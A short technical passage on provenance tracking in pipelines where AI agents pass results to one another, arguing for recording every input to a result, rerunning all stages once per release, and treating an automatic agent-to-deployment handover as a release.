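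An agent may build hours of work on a result from another agent, so a complete list of that result's inputs is worth a few percent of extra running time. A team that uses a security tool for this should check that it records everything that flowed into a file. The CamFlow paper explains that judging a result requires this record, whereas tracing a leak requires a record of everything that flowed out. A tool set up for leaks could show where `metrics.json` went without showing which model produced it.

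Releases are rare enough to justify the most time-consuming checks. The median pipeline in the 714-pipeline study had four stages, so at six minutes per stage, a complete rerun would take 24 minutes. Rerunning everything once per release avoids depending on old results and takes less time than doing so after every commit.

The level of tracking should depend on what could go wrong, whatever the team calls the work. If an agent hands its result to a second agent that deploys the model automatically, the handover is effectively a release and needs the same checks.
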